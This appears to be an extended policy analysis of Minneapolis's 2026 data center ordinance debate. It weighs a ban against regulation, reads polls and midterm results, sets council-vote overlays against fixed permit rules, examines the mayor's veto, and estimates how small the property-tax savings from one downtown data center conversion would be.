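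Unequal gains could also be a reason for strict rules, so supporters of a ban need another reason to prefer one. One is distrust of enforcement. In CBS News' *Activists, city planners dissatisfied with Minneapolis City Council's vote*, Kalani Matus of the Climate Justice Committee, an activist group, said that governments have a long history of writing rules and not following up on them, and that the state's pollution agency had failed to regulate some polluters until enough people made a fuss. A ban is easier to enforce than a noise plan or a promise to buy renewable power, because inspectors only have to check whether a building houses a data center.

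Another reason for a ban is that the city cannot cap electricity or water use. For people mainly worried about consumption, the vetoed ordinance would have provided only information, while a ban would prevent new data centers from adding to consumption within the city.

### Neighborhoods that already have pollution

Environmental justice is the principle that poor communities and communities of color should not bear more than their share of pollution. In May, Chavez said the council had to address environmental justice and water use before the industry grew. Wonsley applied the principle to the administration's August draft, calling it "particularly appalling" that the draft could allow data centers in cultural corridors and green zones. In green zones, the city concentrates environmental and health programs because residents already live with more pollution and fewer resources.

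This was a strong objection to the August draft. But by November 9, every member present had voted for rules that kept new data centers out of those neighborhoods, and the remaining argument was about downtown towers. Chowdhury's point that the industry has repeatedly harmed communities of color concerns its national record and is harder to apply to a few floors of servers on Nicollet Mall. The point became more relevant again after November 21, when the moratorium stopped protecting areas outside downtown.

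### Jobs and empty offices

"We don't need more computers in our downtown," Stevenson said during the November debate. "We need people down here." Data centers need few workers once they are running. Shaffer, who opposed a ban, agreed that they do not create many permanent jobs but argued that they create more than vacant space does.

Stevenson compared a floor of servers with a floor full of people, while Shaffer compared it with an empty one. Shaffer's comparison is more realistic for the next few years because 30 percent of downtown is vacant. Stevenson's could become more realistic later, since an owner who has paid for heavy power and cooling equipment is unlikely to remove it when office tenants or apartments become profitable again.

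If all eight potential data center projects Xcel mentioned went ahead at the maximum of 150,000 square feet each, they would occupy 1.2 million square feet, or about 13 percent of downtown's vacant space. That is too little to crowd people out of downtown or to solve the vacancy problem.

Construction unions want the work that data centers bring. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes the building trades as among the industry's remaining allies nationwide. Their members work on a huge number of large projects, and national leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. Union members often go to packed council meetings to answer complaints that company executives rarely face in person. In Minneapolis, Dan McConell of the Building and Construction Trades Council called converting old buildings to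 new uses "probably the only way out" of the office glut.

Shaffer made the unions' case, telling colleagues that the city had no cranes on its skyline and that the trades needed work. But the rules Shaffer helped write would have required few cranes, because they confined data centers to existing buildings. Electricians and pipefitters would have had work until those buildings were converted. A new campus offers much more work, which may be why the unions asked the city for looser rules.

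Under a ban on data centers, owners could still convert towers into apartments, which is also adaptive reuse, but the ban would not create demand for those apartments. The unions' objection is therefore strongest where a data center is the only project an owner can finance, and weakest where another use would nearly break even.

### The data centers already here, and those that would go elsewhere

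Stevenson's slogan in the committee debate was "No data center in Minneapolis," according to FOX 9. A ban on new data centers would probably not have removed the eight commercial ones already downtown, because Minnesota law generally lets a lawful use continue after a city changes its zoning, although the owner may not be able to expand it. A ban might have helped the owners of those eight by keeping new competitors out of downtown.

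The eight existing downtown data centers also pose a problem for supporters of a ban. The city can examine their record, and if they cause serious noise or pollution, their neighbors should have noticed. Supporters relied more on the industry's conduct elsewhere than on this local record.

Palmisano objected in June that companies told to take their business elsewhere would do so, FOX 9 reported. Supporters of a ban who are concerned about noise want that outcome, since a generator in another city does not disturb anyone in Minneapolis. But if a project moved to a suburb that buys power from the same utility, any effect on electric rates could still reach Minneapolis customers, and the city would have given up the project's taxes.

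A company that leaves Minneapolis has fewer places to go than it did a year ago. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), an article in the left-leaning outlet Truthout, reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the November elections. A ban in one city mostly moves a project elsewhere, but hundreds of bans could reduce how much the industry builds. A supporter who opposes AI expansion in general could reasonably see a Minneapolis ban as helping to do that.

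### What residents told the city and the pollsters

Supporters of a ban also said residents had already decided against data centers. Stevenson said in June that constituents "don't want data centers at all," according to CBS News. When Shaffer called a complete ban "tone deaf" to skilled labor and rising property taxes, Stevenson and Wonsley replied that it was tone deaf to think residents wanted data centers.

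The written comments to the city only partly support the case for a ban. Even among people who chose to comment, slightly fewer than half asked for an outright ban.

A June poll with a random sample is better evidence. The Star Tribune, KARE 11 and the University of Minnesota's journalism school found that two in three likely Minnesota voters would oppose a data center near their homes, and more than three-quarters were concerned about the use of AI in daily life. Interviewers telephoned 800 registered voters who said they were likely to vote in November, chosen at random from a list that included landlines and cell phones, according to the Star Tribune's *Methodology of the June 2026 Minnesota Poll* (2026). The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, too small to put the majority against nearby data centers in doubt.

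The sample is too small to show much about Minneapolis alone. The city has about 7 percent of the state's population, so around 60 of the 800 respondents would live there, giving a margin of error of about 13 points. The question was also about a data center near the respondent's home. Someone living near Lake Harriet could oppose one down the street but not one on the tenth floor of a downtown tower, which is roughly what the November 9 compromise would have allowed.

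The State Fair poll did offer a ban as an answer. Its question was "What are your thoughts on data center regulation?", and 7,326 fairgoers took part, according to the Minnesota Senate's *2026 State Fair Poll Results* (2026):

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause approval of new data centers | 48% |
| Ban data centers from being developed in Minnesota | 30% |
| Keep the current practice | 18% |
| Undecided or no opinion | 3% |

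About 78 percent wanted a pause or a ban, but the pause was much more popular. These respondents were also self-selected, and 31 percent of them were 65 or older. Minneapolis and St. Paul residents made up 39 percent, so the fair survey reached far more city residents than the telephone poll, but the published results do not report their answers separately. The survey did not offer the option of allowing data centers under stricter rules, which was the position of Frey and most council members who opposed the ban. Some respondents who chose a pause might have preferred that option.

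National surveys are consistent with the telephone poll. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 72 percent of voters would oppose a new data center in their community. Few Americans say they know much about the facilities, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), so opinions could shift in either direction as people learn more.

In a survey of 6,800 Americans, only 8 percent of data center opponents said they lived near one, and Axios argued from this that most opposition does not come from neighbors. That figure means little without the share of all Americans who live near a data center, which may be just as low. It is also not evidence against people who are trying to keep a data center from being built near them.

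### The midterm elections

Some council members who wanted a ban called the November 3 midterms largely a referendum on data centers. *US midterms*, by Thornton and Ford, cites a count of at least 45 ballot measures elsewhere to restrict data centers, mostly municipal, nearly all of which had passed or were about to. Eleven Ohio municipalities adopted outright bans, as did Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, with 82 percent of the vote. These results are the best evidence that a ban can win a majority, including outside rural areas. But they come from places where the issue was pressing enough to reach the ballot, so they probably overstate support in an average city.

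In Harwood, North Dakota, by contrast, about three-fourths of voters rejected a measure to slow data center projects after local officials opposed it. Construction of a large data center had already begun there, and one councilman warned that the developer might take the site, and its tax revenue, out of the town.

In a national NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

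The Minnesota races decided by the data center issue involved much larger projects than any planned in Minneapolis. In Hermantown, near Duluth, two opponents of a 1.7-million-square-foot Google data center won council seats, unseating a member who had voted for it the week before. In Pine Island, Mark Lang won two-thirds of the vote for mayor against an incumbent who supported another Google project. Lang said afterward that many residents "aren't really against data centers" and were angry that officials had left them out, according to MPR News' *Data centers a potent political issue in midterms* (2026). One Hermantown voter was undecided about the data center but objected to the secrecy around it.

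Ben Blomgren, who finished first in the council race in Farmington, a Twin Cities suburb, said "the scale is really the issue" and compared a hyperscale site to a refinery and smaller ones to a gas station. Turnout is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Votes rose 48 percent in Farmington and 61 percent in Faribault compared with 2022, but Farmington also had a special mayoral election and both cities had strong fields of candidates. In Pine Island, votes rose 12 percent, slightly below the statewide increase of 13 percent, according to La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers*.

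Minnesotans have opposed small projects as well as hyperscale campuses. Inver Grove Heights imposed its moratorium over the 5-megawatt proposal, Elk River's council rejected a 33-megawatt one, and the backlash in the North Loop drove a developer away from the Star Tribune plant. But Minneapolis had elected its council a year before the midterms, so residents had not recently voted on their members' positions, and those members were almost evenly split.

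### Whether a city can ban a use outright

Wonsley warned that the council could not reject a project solely because the community opposed it. That warning applies where the zoning code already allows data centers. A ban would prohibit new ones throughout the city, so the city would have no permit applications to judge, and the legal dispute would be about the ban itself.

The moratorium does not settle that dispute, because the statute behind it allows only temporary prohibitions. Minnesota law lets cities make permanent rules on the use of land and buildings to promote public health, safety and general welfare. Courts usually uphold a council's zoning decision if it has a rational basis. In *Minnesota Sands v. County of Winona* (2020), the state Supreme Court upheld a county's ban on mining silica sand for industrial use. The mining company had argued that the ban interfered with interstate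 commerce and took its property without compensation.

That decision is encouraging for supporters of a ban because the county prohibited a whole line of business and won. A Minneapolis ban would still carry some legal risk, since the decision did not address data centers or cities, which zone under a different statute from counties. A developer could point to the eight data centers already operating downtown and ask what harm they had done. The city would need to answer with evidence about noise, pollution or strain on public services, and the comments and election results could not substitute for it.

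## Should the council vote on each project? The dispute behind the veto

By November 9, council members had largely agreed on how big a downtown data center could be and what kind of building it could occupy, but they still disagreed about who should approve one. Frey wanted the city to set standards in advance and let owners who met them go ahead, while seven members wanted the council to vote on every site. The choice determines which reasons the city can give for refusing a project and how closely a judge will examine them.

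### Applying the rules or changing them

An owner who applies for a conditional use permit asks the city to apply existing rules. Under section 462.3595 of the state statutes, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Minnesota Statutes* (2026), the council or another body it designates may approve a conditional use if the applicant shows that the project will meet the ordinance's standards. Some standards apply to every conditional use and others to one type, such as data centers. According to the League of Minnesota Cities, a city issues the permit when the applicant meets the standards.

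The statute uses the word "may," which on its face allows the city to refuse a qualified applicant. Minnesota courts have removed most of that discretion. They treat a permit decision as quasi-judicial, meaning that the city applies law to facts as a judge would, and they ask whether the city's reasons were legally sufficient and had a factual basis. Neighbors' opposition alone does not meet that test. In *C.R. Investments v. Village of Shoreview* (1981), the state Supreme Court found a denial arbitrary because the village had relied on vague concerns.

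Neighbors can still defeat a permit if they bring evidence. In *RDNT v. City of Bloomington* (2015), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the city's refusal to let a senior-care campus expand because the city had concrete information, some of it from residents, that the extra traffic would harm the neighborhood.

Adding an overlay district to a property is a rezoning, which changes the rules for that site. Minnesota courts treat rezoning as a legislative act even when it affects a single parcel. In *State, by Rochester Association of Neighborhoods v. City of Rochester* (1978), neighbors challenged the rezoning of a small tract for a condominium building. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the rezoning and said a challenger must show that the decision has no rational basis related to public health, safety, morals or general welfare. Cities get the same deference when they refuse to rezone.

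That standard is low, but the council would still have had to meet it. Wonsley wanted the council to be able to reject a data center because the community opposed it. With an overlay, members could have acted on that opposition, but they would have been wise to give a land-use reason too, such as noise near apartments or the loss of active space downtown. They would not have had to prove the harm in the way a permit denial requires.

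### A 40,000-square-foot project under each system

Suppose the owner of an office tower on Marquette Avenue wants to install 40,000 square feet of servers for outside customers. If the tower's floors are the same size as those in the earlier example, the equipment would take up four of them. The project is too small for the renewable power requirement to apply, and it meets every physical standard.

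Under the August staff draft, the owner would have applied for a conditional use permit. The city would have published a notice at least ten days before a hearing, and the Planning Commission would have decided. Commissioners could have refused the permit if the noise plan was inadequate, or approved it on the condition that the owner test generators only at certain hours. Dislike of AI would not have been a valid reason to refuse, even if 200 people had expressed it at the hearing.

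Section 15.99 of the state statutes gives a city 60 days to approve or deny a zoning request, and the city can take up to 60 more if it notifies the applicant in writing. If the city misses the deadline, the request is automatically approved. For a complete application filed on March 1, the deadline would be April 30, or June 29 with a full extension.

If the commission refused, the owner could appeal to the council within ten days. Opponents could appeal an approval. The council would have to apply the same standards as the commission, so members would not be free to vote as they liked. The side that lost could then go to district court.

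The commission's recent record suggests that the owner would have had good odds. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2025 City Planning Commission Annual Report* (2026), the commission denied ten of 133 applications. Nine of those were for variances, which are exceptions to the zoning rules, and the tenth appears to have been for a site plan, which would mean the commission granted all of the roughly 30 conditional use permits it considered. The council heard appeals on five projects and changed one result, allowing an electric vehicle charging station that the commission had denied. It upheld both of the approvals that were appealed.

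Under the vetoed ordinance, the same owner would have applied for an overlay. The commission would have held a hearing but made only a recommendation, and a council committee would have reviewed it before the full council voted. Approval would have required seven votes, however many members attended, and the mayor could have vetoed it. The council could have refused the overlay even if the project met every physical standard, and the owner's only recourse would have been a lawsuit under the rational-basis test.

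The 60-day law would have applied here too. In *500, LLC v. City of Minneapolis* (2013), the state Supreme Court read the law broadly enough to cover a historic preservation application, and a rezoning is a much clearer case. So the legal deadline would have been the same, April 30 or June 29. The owner might also have needed a separate permit from the commission, because Duininck described the council vote as an addition to the existing process.

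### The case for a council vote

Chowdhury mainly argued that rules go out of date faster than the city can rewrite them. She said the industry's finances and technology change "week by week" and that companies look for gaps in local policies. An up-or-down vote would let the council respond to each project as it came, according to McLaughlin.

The cap on white space illustrates her concern. It limits floor area, while much of the public worry is about electricity. If the power density of equipment doubled, the Marquette Avenue project could use twice as much electricity on the same four floors and still meet every standard. The council could amend the code, but that takes months, and any owner who had a data center running by then would probably keep it.

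State law makes that last problem hard to fix. *Minnesota Statutes 2018* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2018) allows a conditional use permit to stay in effect as long as the owner observes its conditions. *Minnesota Statutes 2017* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2017) generally bars cities from using zoning to set a deadline for an existing lawful use to end. A city that regrets approving a data center therefore has few good options, which is a strong argument for keeping the power to reject one at the start.

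The power to refuse also gives a city leverage. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4-1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center, and the developer sued immediately. The settlement let the project go ahead on 250 acres. In return, the developer agreed to pay $14 million for farmland preservation, community investment and fire services, and to set up a fund to restore the land if the data center closed, according to *Zoning & Land Use*, a guide by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

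The township got those terms only after being sued, and it did not keep the data center out. A hyperscale developer can also afford much larger concessions than the owner of four floors on Marquette Avenue. The Minneapolis council could perhaps have asked for quieter generators or a public use on the ground floor, but probably not for millions of dollars.

Minnesota law may limit bargaining over money as well. In *Harstad v. City of Woodbury* (2018), the state Supreme Court held that the planning statute did not authorize a city to make a developer pay for future road improvements as a condition of approving a subdivision. A council that asked for cash in exchange for an overlay would risk a similar challenge, although *Harstad* was not about rezoning.

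Chowdhury also wanted the council to consider a data center's purpose, including "whether it is a data center for AI surveillance technology," MPR News reported. A zoning vote is poorly suited to this because operators often rent capacity to many companies and, as the AI Now Institute points out, some developers apply before they have any tenants. The council could approve a site that stored hospital records, and a surveillance company could rent space there the next year without another vote. The institute recommends separate laws against harmful uses of AI alongside zoning rules.

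A simpler argument is that elected officials should make decisions this contentious. "We want to have a better say on how we shape our city," Chowdhury told FOX 9. Voters cannot remove the appointed members of the Planning Commission, and the commission itself had recommended a council vote. Chowdhury knew the permit process from serving on the commission in 2025.

Supporters of a council vote could cite the commission's perfect approval rate for conditional use permits as a sign that permits rarely stop projects. The rate is weaker evidence than it looks because owners can read the standards before they apply. Many probably fix or abandon projects that would fail, which is how fixed rules are supposed to work.

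### Why Whiting opposed a ban but backed council votes

Whiting was the only member who rejected the ban and then voted for an ordinance with the approval requirement. News reports of the November votes do not quote an explanation from him, so the best guide to his thinking is what he said in May. He said then that the moratorium would give the city time to find out how to govern well "without dismissing the boon data centers may provide," particularly downtown, according to Daily Planet DC (2026).

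Whiting thought some data centers could help the city, which is a reason to oppose a ban, but he also wanted the city to be careful about them. A vote on each project fits that view, because an overlay would have let him support a project that filled empty floors and reject one that offered little.

Whiting probably had reasons to back the requirement beyond getting some rules passed. If he had voted against adding the overlay on November 12, the amendment would almost certainly have failed, and the council could have passed the committee's unanimous compromise that evening. He may have wanted a compromise that ban supporters could accept, or thought the council would use the power well. Either way, he seems to have thought council votes were worth risking a veto.

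### The mayor's veto letter and the case for fixed rules

In his veto letter, Frey supported regulation in general. He called the staff framework, which he was willing to sign, "one of the strictest data center regulatory frameworks in the country," according to MPR News' *Minneapolis mayor vetoes council’s data center ordinance* (2026). He objected that the zoning and overlay standards in the council's version would create "inconsistent rules" and "lead to arbitrary rule making," CBS News reported. He also argued that downtown needed investment to relieve pressure on property taxes.

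The claim about strictness is debatable. The staff framework was strict about location because it kept new data centers out of most of the city. But hundreds of places have moratoriums or bans, and some cities that allow data centers have tougher individual rules. Tempe, Arizona, requires 500 feet between a data center and the property line of a site with homes. The AI Now Institute would go further and prohibit them in commercial and mixed-use areas, which would rule out downtown Minneapolis.

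Reports of the letter differ on what else Frey opposed. MPR News lists the limit to existing buildings in two downtown districts among his objections. That is hard to reconcile with his office's support for the November 9 version, which also limited data centers to existing buildings downtown. FOX 9 reports that he objected to the changes in primary zoning and to an overlay for each site. If FOX 9 is right, Frey may have objected to the loss of a standing right to apply downtown, not to the limit to existing buildings. In either case, the council vote was the main change between the version his office accepted and the one he vetoed.

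"Arbitrary" has a narrower meaning in court than in the letter, so a council vote would survive a legal challenge if members had a rational reason for it. Frey's point is more persuasive as a complaint about inconsistency. Two owners with nearly identical towers could apply a few months apart and get opposite decisions because a member was absent for one vote or an unpopular project elsewhere had been in the news. Neither owner could have predicted the decision from the ordinance's physical standards.

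Shaffer likewise warned that the overlay would replace clear regulations with a "case-by-case political decision-making process" and could turn every data center into a "political fight," McLaughlin reported. She said she was not "pro-data center," but she thought that a few small data centers in empty buildings would help the city and that the regulations should determine how strict the city was with them.

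Hermantown's experience supports her warning. In October 2025 its council unanimously rezoned more than 200 acres for a data center at a packed meeting that lasted more than five hours. Less than a day later, the city delayed two permits for the project because an opposition group had asked for more environmental review, according to MPR News' *After contentious zoning approval, Hermantown now delays controversial data center's permits* (2025). The dispute continued, and a year later two opponents of the project won council seats. Council members who saw that might hesitate to approve even a small data center.

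Fixed rules would not keep politics out entirely. The developer who wanted the Star Tribune printing plant in the North Loop gave up after a public backlash, although no rule then required a council vote on each data center. Residents could still put pressure on a developer, a landlord or the Planning Commission, but they would lose the ability to stop a project by persuading seven council members to vote no, or enough members to miss the vote.

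Duininck, speaking for investors, told FOX 9 that he had worked with the council on square footage and location, but that the approval amendment was "just a total non-starter." He said developers already had to plan for time, risk and community engagement at the Planning Commission, and that the council was adding a step "to insert themselves in the process." He asked Frey to veto the ordinance so that investors would have a clear process and timeline.

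Duininck's group represents downtown businesses, which have an interest in easier approvals, but his point about risk is sound. The Marquette Avenue owner would have had to prepare a noise plan, a decommissioning plan and estimates of energy and water use before learning whether the council would allow the project. Under a permit system, the owner could compare the plans with the standards and predict the result fairly well before spending much. Duininck's point about time is weaker, since the 60-day law covers both kinds of application. Most of the extra time would have gone into lobbying and meetings before the owner applied.

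Osman made a more tactical objection, that Frey would veto the requirement. This was a good reason to leave the amendment out if the aim was to have rules in place by November 21, but it doesn't show that council votes are bad policy.

### Was it "a de facto ban"?

Frey's strongest claim was that the ordinance would "result in a de facto ban." The council could have approved any project that met the standards, so the ordinance was not a legal ban. His claim was a prediction about how council members would vote and whether developers would apply.

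The council's votes are the best evidence for it. Six members voted for an outright ban on November 12. If those six had opposed every project, approval would have needed all seven other members, including Whiting, and a single absence among the seven would have defeated the Marquette Avenue project. Whiting missed the November 9 committee meeting, and a council vote on a project with the same attendance would have failed.

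However, members who preferred a ban might not have voted against every project. Chughtai wanted to go further than the six-month moratorium but accepted it as progress, and a member like that might have approved a quiet project with good terms. Members who welcomed data centers might also have rejected one next to their constituents' apartments. Chowdhury and others saw a council vote as the next best option after a ban, which suggests that they expected to reject projects often, but not necessarily always.

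A better test would be a city that switched from fixed standards to council votes, ideally one that had a steady flow of applications before the change, left its other rules alone, and has a few years of results since. None of the available examples comes close to meeting these conditions.

In March 2026, Aurora, Illinois, also proposed requiring a council vote on each new data center (City of Aurora, 2026). Before the city imposed a moratorium, new data centers there needed no council approval. Its reasons were much like Chowdhury's. A vote would give the city more flexibility and control and let it evaluate the effects of each project. But the package also included new requirements for noise, vibration, water, energy and emissions, so if applications fell afterward, it would be hard to tell whether the council vote was the cause. A change proposed in March has also had little time to show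 results.

Phoenix has a similar problem because it had no fixed data center rules to compare with what came after. Its zoning ordinance did not define data centers, so officials dealt with them by "informal interpretation" until staff proposed a formal framework in May 2025, according to the City of Phoenix's *Staff Report* (2025).

Marana, Arizona, adopted its first data center ordinance in December 2024, before any developer had made a formal proposal. Data centers there normally need a rezoning, and work on a hyperscale project has still gone ahead. But another landowner sued for $350 million, claiming the rules had lowered its property's value, according to *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception*. To end the suit, the town proposed to waive the rezoning. Any developer would still have had to follow most of the town's standards and offset groundwater use, and the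 landowner would have paid $4 million for public infrastructure.

Both sides in Minneapolis could use that example. The rezoning requirement did not amount to a ban, and the town could ask for concessions. The requirement also drew a very large lawsuit, though the landowner relied on an Arizona law, passed by voters in 2006, that lets owners claim compensation when local rules reduce their property's value. Town council member Jackie McGuire opposed the waiver because it would tie the town to its current rules. "We don't know what we don't know," she said, an argument close to Chowdhury's. The council first voted 4-2 for the waiver, then postponed the decision after a member changed her vote. An investor in Duininck's position would probably find that more alarming than the rezoning rule.

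Saline Township and Hermantown also show that a project can survive a political approval process, but all of these cases involve large sites outside a downtown. Hyperscale projects are worth so much that their developers can pay for lawyers and wait. The owner of a half-empty tower has less at stake and may choose another tenant or another city. A council vote could therefore discourage small projects in Minneapolis more than these examples suggest. Elk River rejected a 33-megawatt proposal, which is closer in size, but one refusal is little evidence of how often councils refuse.

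"De facto ban" is therefore a plausible guess about this council, but the evidence from other places is too limited to confirm it. Frey would have had better evidence for saying that approval would be uncertain for every project and that some developers would not seek it.

As a compromise, Minneapolis could have the council vote on each conditional use permit, since state law lets either the governing body or another designated authority decide. Residents would get a public vote by elected members, and owners would know which standards applied. But members would have to approve any project that met those standards, however many people opposed it. That would probably satisfy neither Wonsley, who wanted the power to refuse, nor Duininck, who did not want another step at the council.

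## Whether data centers would lower residents' property taxes

Frey vetoed the ordinance partly because he thought downtown needed investment to relieve pressure on property taxes. Duininck, Rainville and Whiting similarly argued that a data center raises the value of a half-empty building, so its owner pays more of the city's costs and residents pay less. They are right that residents would pay less, but by a rough estimate from public figures, the effect of a single building is small.

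### How empty offices raise homeowners' bills

Minneapolis sets a levy each year, which is the total property tax it will collect. The city then divides the levy among owners according to the taxable value of their property, as Whiting explained to constituents in May. When office values fall, the levy does not fall with them, so homeowners pay a larger share of it.

Suppose a town needs to raise $100,000 in property taxes, and half of its taxable value is in one office building and half in houses. The homeowners pay $50,000. If the office building loses half its value while the town's spending and the value of the houses stay the same, the houses make up two-thirds of the remaining taxable value, and their owners pay about $67,000.

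The city assessor's *2025 Assessment Report* (Malmquist, 2025) describes the tax on a property as its market value multiplied by a class rate and then by the tax rate. State law sets the class rates. A home worth up to $500,000 has a rate of 1 percent, while commercial property has a rate of 1.5 percent on the first $150,000 and 2 percent on everything above that. Market value times the class rate gives a property's tax capacity, which determines its share of the levy. Losing a dollar of office value therefore raises homeowners' taxes about twice as much as losing a dollar of home value.

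Downtown commercial real estate has been losing value for five years. It fell 13.7 percent in the latest assessment and has fallen nearly 35 percent since 2022, according to Axios' *Office tower value free fall continues* (2026). Residential owners now pay 55.6 percent of the city's property taxes, up from 47.4 percent in 2020. Citywide, the value of commercial and industrial property fell from $13.2 billion in 2023 to about $9.6 billion in 2026, according to Twin Cities Business' *The Growing Tax Base Divide*. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield puts downtown office vacancy at 32.6 percent, slightly above the city's figure.

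FOX 9's *Minneapolis, St. Paul property tax hikes proposed* reported that Frey said in August that the values behind the current budget largely reflect 2024, which he called "the low point." The assessor's figures do not yet support calling 2024 the low point, because the latest assessment, which covers the market through October 2025, still shows a steep drop.

For 2027, Frey proposed raising the levy by 11.3 percent, which would cost the owner of a median-value home about $409 a year, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis' budget deficit requires job cuts, higher property taxes*. The council had not adopted the increase as of December 3, and in recent years the final levy has usually been lower than the mayor's first proposal. Hennepin County, which taxes the same homes, has proposed an 8.1 percent increase, which it blames partly on falling property values downtown.

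City officials also attribute part of a $30 million budget deficit to downtown. A data center would help less with that, because the city sets the levy as a dollar amount. A more valuable building changes how the levy is divided among property owners without increasing the total. The council could raise the levy as the tax base grows, but then residents would get more services or fewer cuts instead of lower bills.

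### How the Sleep Number building came to sell for $235 million

The tax argument relies heavily on one building, 1001 Third Avenue South, designed around 1980 to hold a data center. DCI Technology Holdings owned it in 2016, when the mattress maker then named Select Comfort signed a 15-year lease for 211,000 square feet of offices (GlobeSt, 2016), a little over two-fifths of the building.

Legacy Investing, a Virginia developer, has a record of putting data centers in old offices. It took over the building in 2019 and carried out the basement expansion to 21 megawatts. The conversion cost more than $70 million, according to an automated news summary on daily.dev.

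Legacy sold the whole property in January 2026 for $235 million to two investment firms, Cloud Capital and Arcapita. The Minnesota Star Tribune calculated that the price was more than eight times the assessor's early 2025 valuation, which implies a valuation of just under $30 million. It was the highest price paid for a Minneapolis office building since 2019. The Sleep Number buyers paid almost six times as much per square foot as the buyers of the Wells Fargo Center, a skyscraper with twice the floor area that sold in 2024 for little more than a third of the price.

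The buyers paid for an existing lease as well as the building. Arcapita (2026) described the deal as the purchase of a 21-megawatt data center, mostly leased long term to an AI and cloud company, with plans to add 10 megawatts. It did not mention the offices. According to Bloomberg's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, is the main tenant and leases 20 megawatts.

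The future of the offices has since become less certain. Sleep Number went into Chapter 11 bankruptcy, and Sleep Country Canada bought its business in August for $529.5 million, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm that advised the buyer. If the new owner gives up the headquarters, one of the city's most valuable office buildings could be largely empty above the basement.

### What one conversion would save a homeowner

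Suppose the assessor raised the building's value from $30 million to the full sale price. To estimate what the owner of a $400,000 home would save, assume that:

- the whole $205 million increase is taxable as commercial real estate;
- the levy and the value of every other property stay the same;
- Minneapolis contributes 40 percent of the added tax capacity to a regional pool and gets none of it back;
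- the city's total tax capacity is about $610 million;
- the homeowner now pays $6,000 a year, and the whole bill falls by the same percentage as the city's tax rate.

The regional pool is part of the Twin Cities fiscal disparities program, which Minnesota created in 1971 to share the benefits of business growth among communities. Each of the 177 participating communities contributes part of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax base, and the state redistributes the pool by formula. The contribution is about 40 percent of that growth, according to a worksheet from the suburb of Ramsey (City of Ramsey, 2013). For 2026, the pool holds 36 percent of the region's total commercial and industrial tax base (Guerrero-Combs and Rodman, 2026, *Update on Fiscal Disparities Program*).

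The $610 million total is also an estimate. Guerrero-Combs and Rodman report that Minneapolis's commercial tax base fell by $25.2 million, or 13.3 percent, for 2026, which leaves about $165 million. Commercial property makes up nearly 27 percent of the city's tax capacity, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minneapolis' total property value falls for second consecutive year* (2025). Dividing $165 million by 27 percent gives about $610 million. If the 27 percent also covers industrial property, the true total is higher and the saving is smaller.

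The homeowner's property tax bill, a little over $6,000 for a $400,000 home, comes from FOX 9's *Minneapolis council member warns of property tax spike amid projected budget shortfall*.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added market value | $235 million − $30 million | $205 million |
| Added tax capacity | 2% of $205 million | $4.1 million |
| Contribution to the regional pool | 40% of $4.1 million | $1.64 million |
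| Tax capacity left in Minneapolis | $4.1 million − $1.64 million | $2.46 million |
| Share of the city's enlarged tax base | $2.46 million ÷ $612 million | 0.4% |
| Saving on a $6,000 bill | 0.4% of $6,000 | About $24 a year |

Repeating the biggest data center success in downtown Minneapolis would save this homeowner about $2 a month, offsetting roughly 6 percent of the one-year increase Frey proposed.

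Changing the assumptions does not change the answer much. Axios gives the building's earlier assessment as $46 million instead of $30 million, which would lower the saving to about $22. The county spreads its levy over a much larger area, so its part of the bill would fall by less than 0.4 percent. But Minneapolis would get some of its contribution back, since it is one of the program's largest net recipients in 2026. Even if the city kept the entire $4.1 million, the saving would be only about $40. The program also helps the city when values fall, because Minneapolis then contributes less and the rest of the region absorbs part of the loss.

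Duininck has made a much larger claim. When Legacy was planning a data center at the former Star Tribune printing plant, he said the project could raise the site's value by hundreds of millions of dollars and bring in "tens of millions of dollars of property tax," according to CBS News' *Data center company acquires former Minnesota Star Tribune printing site*. The $400,000 home pays about 1.5 percent of its value in tax each year, and commercial property pays roughly twice that rate. At 3 percent, a $205 million increase in value would bring in about $6 million a year across all local governments. Duininck's figure is plausible as a total over several years, but $20 million a year would require about $670 million in added value, more than three times that increase.

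City staff told the council in August that data center retrofits could shift some of the tax burden away from residents, but that the net benefit to the city's finances was hard to determine and would vary by project (Martucci, 2026, *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city*).

### Why the assessor might not use the sale price

The $24 estimate treats the sale price as the assessed value, but the two often differ. Assessors consider sales of similar properties and, for commercial buildings, income and expenses, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Market value*. Using only the latest sale price would nearly eliminate the property tax on the Lumber Exchange Building, another downtown building, which sold for $1 in February although the assessor had valued it at $7.6 million.

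The sale also came too late to lower next year's tax bills. The 2025 assessment used sales from October 2023 through September 2024 and determined taxes payable in 2026. On that schedule, a sale in January 2026 first counts in the 2027 assessment, which determines taxes payable in 2028. The city mails valuation notices in March, and the Sleep Number building's next notice should give a much better figure for this calculation than the sale price does.

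The buyers may argue for a lower assessment. Much of what they paid reflects the rent they expect from Core42, and an owner can appeal an assessment that seems to count a favorable lease as part of the building's value. The taxable value could also fall later, because one tenant has nearly all of the data center's capacity. If that tenant left or negotiated a lower rent, the value would drop and homeowners would pay a larger share of the levy, as they did when downtown's office towers lost value.

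A bigger problem is probably that Minnesota does not charge property tax on most business machinery. Servers therefore add nothing to the tax base, and some of the power and cooling equipment may not either. Dave Higgins, who runs a downtown development corporation in St. Paul, guessed in Twin Cities Business' *Pros, Cons, and Complexities of Downtown Data Centers* that only 20 to 30 percent of a downtown data center's value is subject to real estate tax. If that applied to the $235 million price, the building's taxable value would be $47 million to $71 million, and the homeowner would save $2 to $5 a year. That is probably too pessimistic, because Higgins counted the servers in a data center's total value, while the sale price presumably did not include Core42's servers.

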